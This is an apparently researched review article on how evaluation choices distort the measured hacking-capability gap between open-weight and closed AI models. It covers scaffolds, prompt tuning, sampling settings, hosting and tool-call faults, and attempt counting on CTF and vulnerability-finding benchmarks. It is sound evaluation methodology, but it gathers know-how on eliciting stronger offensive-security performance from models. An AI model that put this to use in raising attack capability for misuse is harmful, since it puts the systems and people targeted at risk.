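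The practitioners' claim has the opposite implication for open-weight models. *Cochise* cites earlier work in which extra structure helped smaller models attack networks of several machines. If the best closed models can manage with a bare loop but open-weight models still need that structure, a test that gives both a bare loop will exaggerate the gap between them. Attackers don't have to use the evaluator's scaffold, since anyone who can download the weights can also download IronCurtain.

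## Prompts, hints and narrowed tasks

Even in the same scaffold, two models can get an unequal test if the instructions suit one better than the other. A prompt can tell the model how to format an answer, show it a solved example, recommend a tool or point it towards the flaw. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live CTF with AI-assisted players, found that the main bottleneck was often players' poor prompting and missing context, not the model's reasoning.

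### Prompts tuned on one model and reused on another

People usually improve a prompt by watching a model fail, changing the wording and trying again, so the prompt ends up suited to that model. Three experiments outside hacking tested how well such prompts transfer to other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used software to tune prompts for chess puzzles on several models, then tried each prompt on the others. Average accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

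*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported less encouraging results. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, a prompt tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% and left about 90% of their answers unchanged. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. These prompts usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and the closed GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompts.

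A reused prompt may therefore help both models and still distort the gap in favor of the one its author worked with. That was the open-weight model in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment, but in hacking it has probably been the closed model more often. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents such as EnIGMA did well only with closed models like o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attributes this to the open-weight models' weaker agent skills and a shortage of training data. That explanation is plausible, but prompts written around closed models would produce the same pattern.

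### How InterCode-CTF went from 29% to 95%

The best-known example of a prompt-driven jump is on InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level test set. Three scores appeared between March and December 2024, the last from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Its paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compares all three with the original 2023 score.

| Evaluation | Model | Tasks solved | Share |
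|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | Not named in Palisade's comparison | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade, 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 | 95% |

Palisade's agent was simple. The model wrote down a thought before each command, made one plan along the way and had up to 30 turns. The agent worked on Kali Linux with common tools already installed, and it used OpenAI's structured output feature to keep its commands in the right format. It had five attempts at each task.

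Every row has a different model, so the table alone can't show how much of the rise came from better elicitation. In Palisade's other runs, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks (30%) with a single attempt and a setup close to the original one. It solved 79 (92%) in the final agent, where it also did the planning. That is a rise of about 62 points with no change of model. Using o1-preview as the planner instead added only two more tasks.

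The wording of the prompt explains only part of the 62-point rise. Repetition could account for perhaps a third of it, since ten attempts instead of one had already raised GPT-4o from 30% to 50% in the old setup. Palisade also removed or reduced parts of the final agent one at a time. The agent solved 8 fewer tasks without structured output, 4 fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and 3 fewer when either the plan or the extra software was removed. With the smaller GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o, it solved 10 fewer, a larger drop than any change to the setup caused. These losses don't add up to the full rise, presumably because five attempts and the remaining parts made up for whatever was missing.

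Nobody ran Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's agent, so the exact share of the rise from 29% to 95% that came from the change of setup, rather than the change of model, is unknown. GPT-4o scored 30% in the old setup, close to Gemini's 29%, which suggests that most of the rise came from the change of setup. Gemini might still have gained less from the same changes, particularly from a feature that OpenAI built for its own models.

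The choice of model mattered a good deal in the old setup, where GPT-4 solved 47% of the tasks and o1-preview 57%. GPT-4o trailed GPT-4 there by 14 tasks. An evaluator who stopped at that point would have concluded that the newer model was much worse at hacking, when it could reach 92% with better support. (Palisade didn't report GPT-4's score in the improved agent, so the true order of the two is unknown.)

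A related experiment swapped the model inside another hacking agent. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that o1-preview solved 11 more InterCode-CTF tasks than GPT-4 Turbo. But to save money, the researchers tested o1-preview only on the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed and assumed it could solve the rest, so its score could not fall below GPT-4 Turbo's.

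Palisade also dropped 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available. If the 72 tasks that EnIGMA solved were all among the 85 that Palisade kept, EnIGMA's score on those would be 85%, and Palisade's lead would be about 10 points instead of 23.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) contrasts the 92% with the original 40% and attributes both to GPT-4o, but Palisade's earlier paper attributes the 40% to GPT-4. The correct same-model comparison is 30% against 92%, which supports the 2025 paper's point more strongly.

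Comparisons with open-weight models need the same care. Zhuo and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B in an improved version of the EnIGMA scaffold, and it solved 65.9% of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt at each. Palisade's 95% is 29 points higher, but its agent had four more attempts at each task and used prompts its developers had spent weeks improving, while nobody had done equivalent work for Qwen.

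### Paying outsiders to find a better setup

A single team may miss a good approach. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade cite Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero changed the agent used on a Meta security test and raised the success rate on one type of memory bug from 5% to 100%. They propose offering prizes and letting many teams compete to get the best performance from AI.

Palisade tried this in March 2025 with the training platform Hack The Box. The competition had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges, which Palisade had aimed to make hard enough that its own 2024 agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, and the best finished 20th among 403 registered teams, in the top 5%. The prize money totaled $7,500.

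The entries took very different amounts of work. The team behind CAI, the security scaffold from Alias Robotics, reported about 500 hours of development. An individual competitor reported spending 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code and adjusting separate prompts for the two kinds of challenge. In those prompts, the competitor told the model not to guess plausible-sounding flags, to inspect the task before choosing a strategy and to use tools that language models can use easily. Both entries solved 19 challenges, as did Palisade's second entry, an off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for CTFs.

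Scores in the competition were too close to the maximum to show whether the other 483 hours had helped. Cyber Apocalypse, a larger event later that month with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams, could show this. CAI solved 20 challenges and placed around the top 10%, while Palisade's Claude Code solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that their setup couldn't handle external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The two agents had tied a few days earlier, so a prompt and setup that work well on one set of tasks may do badly on another.

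The competition is better evidence for using bounties than for the size of any gap between models. Petrov and Volkov don't break down the results by model, and some of the lead over Palisade's older agent may come from newer models. To compare open-weight and closed models this way, organizers would need to offer separate prizes for each and attract similar effort to both.

### Sampling settings on CTFTiny

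Evaluators also choose how much randomness goes into a model's writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software picks token i with probability

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. If the best token scores 2 higher than its only rival, the software picks the rival 12% of the time at T = 1 but only about 0.1% of the time at T = 0.3. A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Low values of either make commands more predictable, and high values give a stuck agent more chances to try something different.

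Too much randomness does harm. In *HackSynth* (2024), the share of a hacking agent's commands that caused errors was stable up to a temperature of 1 and rose above that. At a temperature of 2, the agent always made its own test machine unusable before it had worked through 100 challenges.

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, studied these settings in more detail. They ran seven models in the D-CIPHER scaffold on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges they selected from NYU CTF Bench. All seven used D-CIPHER's default settings, with temperature and top-p at 1.0 and replies of at most 4,096 tokens. Among the closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and GPT-4.1 40%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-235B solved 28%, DeepSeek V3 22% and Llama 4 Maverick 8%. The best closed model led the best open-weight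 one by 48 points.

Shao and colleagues then varied the settings, but only for two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The ranges below are the percentages in their appendix, converted back into the number of challenges solved out of 50.

| Setting | Values tried | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Near 0 to 1.0 | 28 to 33 | 17 to 21 |
| Top-p | 0.25 to 1.0 | 26 to 34 | 15 to 21 |
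| Longest reply | 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | 20 to 38 | 10 to 20 |

The limit on reply length had by far the largest effect, and a bad choice roughly halved either model's score. The limit also changed the gap between the models. In the appendix, Claude leads GPT-4.1 by 16 points when the limit is 4,096 tokens and by 40 points when it is 8,192.

The best limit is unclear, however, because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. According to the main text, both models peaked at 4,096 tokens, where Claude solved 38 challenges. The appendix lists 38 for Claude at 8,192 tokens and 28 at 4,096. The main text also recommends a temperature near 1.0 because Claude solved 38 challenges there, but the appendix lists 33, the same as at a temperature near zero. The paper therefore gives Claude scores of 38, 33 and 28 at the same default settings. Either some of the labels are wrong or chance can change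 the score by ten challenges, in which case the smaller effects of temperature and top-p may be noise.

The study's bigger omission is that nobody varied the settings for the open-weight models, and the defaults may have suited them badly. DeepSeek's documentation, which appears on Replicate's *deepseek v3* page, gives 0.3 as the most suitable temperature for its V3 model, and DeepSeek's own service converts a request for 1.0 into 0.3. Shao and colleagues used a different host, Together AI, which may not have made that conversion. Whether this lowered DeepSeek V3's score is unknown, but the 48-point gap compares Claude at what the main text calls its best settings with open-weight models at settings that nobody had checked for them.

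### Recognising a flaw in a chosen passage

An evaluator can also help a model by shrinking the task. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it showcased several old bugs the model had found in major software. Within two days, the security company AISLE published a response, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which its founder, Fort, argues that small, cheap models can do much of the same analysis. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

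For the main test, Fort gave each model only the function containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The prompt explained what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked the model to assess the function's security. Each model gave a single reply, with no tools. All eight found the flaw. Most were open-weight, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, but the group also included Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

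The models differed more on a subtler flaw, from OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B said the code was robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when a number wraps around, which is central to this bug. Like IronCurtain's bug-specific guidance, such a hint gives the model part of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure.

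A model that calls everything vulnerable would also get eight out of eight, so a model must also recognize when code doesn't have the bug. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. They had found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on the repaired code, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time.

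False alarms matter much more in a large codebase than in a test with one function. If a share b of all functions is flawed, and the model flags a share s of the flawed ones and a share f of the sound ones, then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

Fort's results give a detection rate of s = 1 and a false-alarm rate of f = 2/3. At those rates, if one function in a hundred were flawed, only 1.5% of the alarms would be real. The actual figure would probably be higher, because f was measured on freshly repaired functions, which look unusually like flawed ones. Even so, a score of eight out of eight is weak evidence of performance in a real search. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, whereas Mythos had searched the haystack.

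The comparison with Mythos is also unequal because Fort never ran Mythos on the isolated functions. If Mythos had scored eight out of eight as well, the test would have been too easy to separate the models. On a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer, while the closed models GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised false alarms. This result is a reason not to assume that models rank in the same order on all security work, although it rests on a single snippet that was probably in their training data.

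### Finding the flaw in a large codebase

AISLE replied to its critics that software can choose which code to examine. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple pipeline that feeds a model every file in turn, so the model never has to choose where to look. The model first writes a briefing on where untrusted data enters the file. It then looks for bugs, guided by a set of questions and a worked example. Finally, several rounds of review remove weak findings, aided by text searches through the rest of the code.

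Fort tested six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with three runs on the original and three on the repaired version. Three of the six were also in the earlier test on the isolated function.

| Model | Isolated function: found flaw / cleared repair | Whole file in pipeline: found flaw / cleared repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b (open-weight) | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
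| GPT-OSS-20b (open-weight) | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B (open-weight) | 3 of 3 / 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 / 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | Not tested | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | Not tested | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Not tested | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b stopped reporting the repaired flaw, but both it and Qwen3 32B missed the real one more often. These results are rough, with only three runs each. A model also passed the repair test as long as it didn't report the repaired flaw, even if it reported others that didn't exist.

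The pipeline then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, so AISLE took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. This is good evidence that a crude pipeline can find new bugs without anyone pointing to the right passage, but the scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, so it isn't evidence about open-weight models. Fort tested the three open-weight models only afterwards, on a file that contained one of the new bugs. All three recognised it in most or all of their runs.

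AISLE's later success has the same limitation. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three officially catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the tie is between the two companies' systems.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, independent researcher clearbluejar ran the pipeline with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. The target was the whole subsystem around the FreeBSD flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Both models recognised the flaw when given only the right file, but the pipeline didn't report it with either model on the full subsystem. Gemma dismissed the problem, citing a safety check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged it, but the pipeline dropped it because only one of three review rounds judged it valid.

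The misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 new runs when clearbluejar repeated its scan of the relevant file. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeats of the review. An evaluator who relied on each model's first run would have recorded zero for both, but counting those runs, their chances of success at those stages were closer to 94% (17 of 18) and 73% (11 of 15).

Repetition didn't eliminate the false alarms. The pipeline had approved 30 of Gemma's findings, but when clearbluejar checked them all against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the original flaw. GPT-OSS-20b's 21 approved findings were also mostly false alarms. An extra stage, which asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut Gemma's list to 5 findings and GPT-OSS-20b's to 4. Since the original flaw wasn't on Gemma's list, clearbluejar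 gave it to the new filter separately, and the filter kept it in all five runs.

The extra stage is promising, but clearbluejar designed it after seeing these false alarms, tried it on one subsystem and teaches a paid course on this way of working. No closed model took the same test. A stronger model might have produced a shorter list before filtering, or it might have needed the filter just as much. The gap between open-weight and closed models at this task depends on which is true.

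### From a flaw to a working attack

Exploiting a vulnerability is even harder than finding one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an assessment of the sceptics' arguments, compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making the tool that opens it. Mythos found a vulnerability in FreeBSD and built an exploit for it without human help.

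Fort asked the small models only to reason about an exploit. The prompt listed which of the system's usual protections were missing, and Fort then credited the models with identifying those same facts. When Fort described the main practical obstacle to an attack, none of the models proposed the solution that Mythos had used. Several suggested plausible alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort says the experiment doesn't show open-weight models discovering and exploiting the bug on their own, but expects that tools would narrow the gap.

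Tests that do run the code suggest a wide gap remains, at least for browser exploits, where Kimi K3 never reached ExploitBench's top mark. The same open-weight model can therefore appear to match frontier models or fall far behind them, depending on whether the evaluator asks it to recognise a flaw, search for one or exploit it.

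## Hosting and tool-call faults

Two evaluators can test an open-weight model with the same scaffold, prompts and tasks and still get different scores, because they may have used copies hosted by different companies. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, and some may install them badly. Evaluators are less likely to have this problem with a closed model, because it has few hosts.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, launched an index in August 2026 that measures how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. Hosts alter models to make them faster or cheaper, and some introduce bugs. The firm runs the official weights itself with the developer's recommended settings, then compares each host with that reference on three tests: calling tools, answering hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents. A host that matches the reference scores 100%. The table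 combines autumn 2026 figures from *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and Artificial Analysis' Japanese page on GLM-5.2.

| Model | Hosts rated for accuracy | Accuracy compared with the reference | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 15 | 78% to 104% | 0% to 31.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73% to 100% | Not listed |
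| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95% to 101% | 0% to 8.8% |

The choice of host barely affects Kimi K3's accuracy but matters a lot for the other two models. None of the three tests involves hacking, so the effect on hacking scores is uncertain. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on a hacking test and an open-weight model would score 50 at the reference. If hacking scores fall in proportion, a host at 75% of the reference would lower the open-weight model's score to 37.5 and widen the measured gap from 10 points to 22.5.

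### The path of one tool call

Suppose a hacking agent needs to read a website's source code. The request passes through five steps:

1. The scaffold sends the host the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. A chat template, which comes with the model, turns all of this into one long text, with special markers that show where each message starts and ends. With a wrong template, the model gets a prompt unlike those it saw in training.
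3. The model writes its reply, using more markers to set off the tool's name and the command. It can make a mistake here, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist, or the host can cut the reply short.
4. A parser at the host finds the tool call in the reply and converts it into a standard form. If the parser is too strict, it discards a usable call.
5. The scaffold runs the command and starts the next round. Some scaffolds lose the model's earlier reasoning at this point.

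Any software between the scaffold and the host, such as the proxy Iozzo used for the open-weight models, adds another place where a call can go wrong.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a real case. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models, and one of its users tried it with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on a test of 4,000 requests. Moonshot AI's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but vLLM produced only 218.

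Two of the three causes were in the template step. vLLM didn't pass on a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also changed empty messages into a form that the template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. The third cause was the parser, which expected labels such as "functions.search:2" and discarded the whole call when the model wrote "search:2".

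After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 calls still failed, some of them because of an error by the model itself, which called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot AI's service prevents this error with a component that stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool, so the service's perfect record depends on both the weights and this component.

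Other hosts had similar trouble. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared hosts on 4,000 requests using the same version of Kimi K2. Every attempted tool call was valid at several hosts, but only 72% to 73% were valid at four others. The rates for the unmodified open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang were 76% and 73%, so those four hosts may have been running something close to the standard software.

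A host can also return perfectly valid calls but make them at the wrong times. Moonshot AI checks this with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made. The official service averaged only 84% when Moonshot AI tested it repeatedly, because the model's output is partly random. One host, Nebius, scored 50.6%. It had called tools 644 times, about half as often as the official service, and an agent that doesn't call tools can't hack anything.

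Moonshot AI competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi K2, so it benefits from showing that they are unreliable. But Artificial Analysis found the same kind of problem with GPT-OSS-120b, which scored 37% on the tool-calling test at the reference and 22% at some hosts.

### Rounded numbers

Hosts can save memory through quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits each. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał tested how this affects accuracy on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 4-bit version matched the full 16-bit model at less than a third of the size. A 2-bit version scored noticeably lower and wrote about a quarter more text on the tasks that it and the full model both solved. A 1-bit version did no better than random guessing on a multiple-choice science test.

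Schwartz (2026) had a much worse experience with quantized open-weight models, reporting in *auto-bench* that most of those tried in agents didn't work. A quantized Gemma 4, for example, got stuck in loops or couldn't call tools with the correct syntax. Schwartz adds that finding a working setup takes trial and error across dozens of settings, so bad settings may explain many of the failures that users attribute to quantization.

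The hosts' results also suggest that the number of bits doesn't reliably indicate quality. DeepInfra and Nebius both offer GLM-5.2 in a 4-bit format, but DeepInfra reached 73% of the reference and Nebius 100%. A 4-bit format also doesn't necessarily mean that the host has degraded the model, because the reference versions of Kimi K3 and GPT-OSS-120b already store part of the model in 4 bits, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

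### Lost reasoning and shortened memory

Many models write out reasoning before each tool call, including plans and theories that the next step depends on. MiniMax (2025) tested its open-weight M2 model with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds. Without it, the score fell from 87 to 64 on a customer-service test, from 44.0 to 31.4 on a web research test and from 75.7 to 67.9 on GAIA. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, it fell only from 69.4 to 67.2. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* summarises later MiniMax experiments that also found losses, but with software engineering among the areas where they were largest.

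The reasoning often disappears because of the message format that scaffolds use. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, MiniMax blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which has no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model. Closed models have some protection against this. LiteLLM's developer guide *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* explains that Anthropic's interface rejects a tool result if the reasoning before it is missing, and that OpenAI's newer Responses interface stores the reasoning on OpenAI's servers. An evaluator who leaves out the reasoning gets an error message with Claude, but may just get a low score with an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a similar check that the company has since added to its own service.

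Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* cites a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's models when they use the Responses interface. That is about the same as the 2.2 points MiniMax M2 lost on the benchmark in the common format. There is no closed-model result to compare with the much larger loss on customer service, so that loss doesn't show that the common format lowers the scores of open-weight models by 20 points more than those of closed models.

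Hosts also limit how much text a model can read and write. Some cut off GLM-5.2's replies before it had finished reasoning, and at the strictest host it scored no more than half the reference on the academic questions. The effect of limits on reading is harder to assess. Kimi K3 can read a million tokens on most hosts but only 205,000 on Databricks, where it still reached 95% of the reference. But the long-document test uses only about 100,000 tokens per question, so it couldn't detect a problem that starts at 205,000.

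A host's context limit might affect a long hacking run. Some scaffolds summarise the agent's record when the context is 90% full, which would happen after about 185,000 tokens at Databricks and 900,000 elsewhere. With the same scaffold, the agent at Databricks would lose details of its early work much sooner.

### Time-outs, rate limits and MiniMax M3

Sometimes the host returns no usable answer. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models at different hosts and encountered rate limits, time-outs and empty replies. The service relaying the requests didn't give one host the correct setting for how long GPT-OSS-120b should reason, so the model performed equally well at the low, medium and high levels. Hosts were also worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than more established models. This is a problem for estimates of the gap because evaluators want to test models as soon as they come out.

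Scaffolds usually repeat a failed request, but long runs give failures many chances to occur. If a share e of requests still fails after all the repeats, and a run needs n requests, then

chance that a run hits at least one such failure = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

One host in the table failed 31.6% of requests for GPT-OSS-120b. If the failures were independent, a request and three repeats would all fail 1% of the time. Failures tend to cluster, so the true figure could be higher. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per Cybench attempt, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145. With one request per tool call, a 1% failure rate would interrupt 19% of 21-call runs and 77% of 145-call runs. Equally unreliable hosting would therefore disadvantage a model that works in many small steps far more.

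The July 2026 study by Kassianik and colleagues also shows how such failures affected a real score. They gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench challenges. They accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly and the others through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. For each model accessed through OpenRouter, they chose one main host and two substitutes, so the answers in a single test could come from three different companies.

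MiniMax M3 scored 76.5%. Six of its 117 attempts failed because of the host or the connection. Four timed out on every retry, one lost its connection and one returned an unreadable response. Kassianik and colleagues counted all six as failures because they wanted to measure the model and its host together. Excluding them raises the score to about 81%. If all six had succeeded, the score would have been 81.6%, and GPT-5.5's lead would have shrunk from 17.6 points to 12.5.

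Other models were rerun after failures. The appendix lists three GPT-5.5 runs that failed because of usage quotas before the one that counted, as well as repeats after errors for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Restarting a test after hitting a quota is reasonable, but as a result only some access problems lowered a model's score.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that "model names alone are insufficient operating-point identifiers", where an operating point is a model together with its test conditions, including the tools, spending limit and scoring rule. Their clearest example is a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 9.4% on Cybench on July 10, when it refused most of the tasks, and 87.2% on July 23, after the evaluators' account passed an OpenAI verification check. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the changes to verification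 alone, since OpenAI may also have altered the service in between.

### Telling a hosting fault from a model's mistake

The simplest check is to run the same requests on the developer's own service, or on a careful installation of the official weights. If the calls succeed there, the first host is probably at fault. But the developer's service may correct the model's mistakes, as Moonshot AI's does, and Moonshot's also had the highest failure rate of any Kimi K3 host in Artificial Analysis' data. Epoch AI notes that developers' services often have weaker data security, so evaluators may not want to send them private test questions. Hosting arrangements can also limit which tests are possible, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 for this reason.

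Logs can narrow the cause down further. Time-outs and rate limits leave error codes. A reply with reasoning but no answer or tool call is another warning sign. MiniMax, which publishes its own test for hosts, says a correct installation should never produce such a reply. To check for template faults, the evaluator can build the full prompt by hand and send it straight to the model. When the vLLM user did this, most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the model could make the calls and that vLLM was preparing the prompt incorrectly.

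Repeating a failed call at the same host reveals temporary faults. A wrong template will usually cause the same failure again, so the evaluator also has to try another host. If the raw output contains a malformed call at every well-configured host, the mistake is the model's. The evaluator should repeat only the attempts in which the logs show a hosting fault, because repeating every unsuccessful attempt would give the model extra tries at the challenges that are hard for it.

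Whether a hosting fault should count depends on the purpose of the score. A company choosing a service needs the failures included, because its staff will run into them. To estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, the evaluator should fix the fault and test again, since the attacker can change hosts, correct the template or run the model privately. A less skilled attacker might never work out what was wrong, but that obstacle can disappear as soon as someone publishes a fix that anyone can download, as Moonshot AI did with its corrected template for Kimi K2.

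## Attempts, turns and token limits

Evaluators also choose how many attempts a model gets at each task and how long each attempt can last. Many published scores count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving the task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

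*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of attempts behind several published results. Cybench used 3, OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini used 12, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 27% with 3 attempts, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30. Comparing scores from different reports could therefore show a 69-point gap even if both reports had tested the same model.

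Giving both models the same number of attempts removes that error, but the size of the gap still depends on how many attempts they get. For illustration, the table assumes that each model's chance of success is the same on every task.

| Attempts per task | Open-weight model, 10% per attempt | Closed model, 30% per attempt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 39 |
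| 12 | 72% | 99% | 27 |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 4 |

In practice, nobody knows p. Evaluators run the task n times, count the c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With 3 successes in 12 runs, 84 of the 220 possible groups of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is 62%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula gives only 58%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

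*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate also needs many more runs than k to be stable. For example, Kimi K3 completed all of AISI's 32-step range in one of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That gives an estimated pass@1 of 10% and an estimated pass@10 of 100%, but the true chance of success per run could be below 1% or above 40%.

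### From one task to a whole benchmark

The first formula works for a single task and can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average. Suppose a model averages 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. After 30 attempts its score is still 10%, but the formula would give 96%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with mathematics problems and attempts to bypass models' safeguards. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance across all the problems fell much more slowly when a few of them had a tiny chance of success. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries usually looks impossible in a test with ten. Extrapolations to large numbers of attempts, such as OpenAI's estimate of 367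 for GPT-OSS, therefore depend on assumptions about tasks that the model has hardly ever solved.

More attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One model has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other has 5%, 10% and 25%. With a single attempt, the first model leads 53% to 13%. With 20 attempts, it trails 67% to 84%, because it has almost certainly solved only the two easy problems.

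This matters for real hacking tests because models are often inconsistent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several countries' AI institutes gave two unnamed open-weight models ten attempts at each of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the tasks, and the other did so for 45. For about half the tasks, the rule for combining attempts could therefore decide whether a task counted as solved.

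### Attempts that affect each other

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Restarting the agent on a clean machine with the same prompt comes close to meeting this assumption, but much of what evaluators call an attempt does not. Kassianik and colleagues let a model submit up to three flags within a single run, and all three guesses are based on the same record of work. If the model has misread the challenge, the second and third guesses will probably be wrong too.

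Attempts can also build on each other. Wei and colleagues had a model read its own failed run and rewrite its instructions before the next one. This worked better than plain repetition, so the ordinary formula would have underestimated what the model could do in the same number of tries. On a live system, a failed attempt can instead make later ones harder, for example if a failed login locks the account.

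Evaluators can't get around this by recounting old results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that reusing a run isn't the same as getting a new independent outcome. Ten runs reshuffled into hundreds of groups still provide only ten runs' worth of evidence.

### What longer runs reveal

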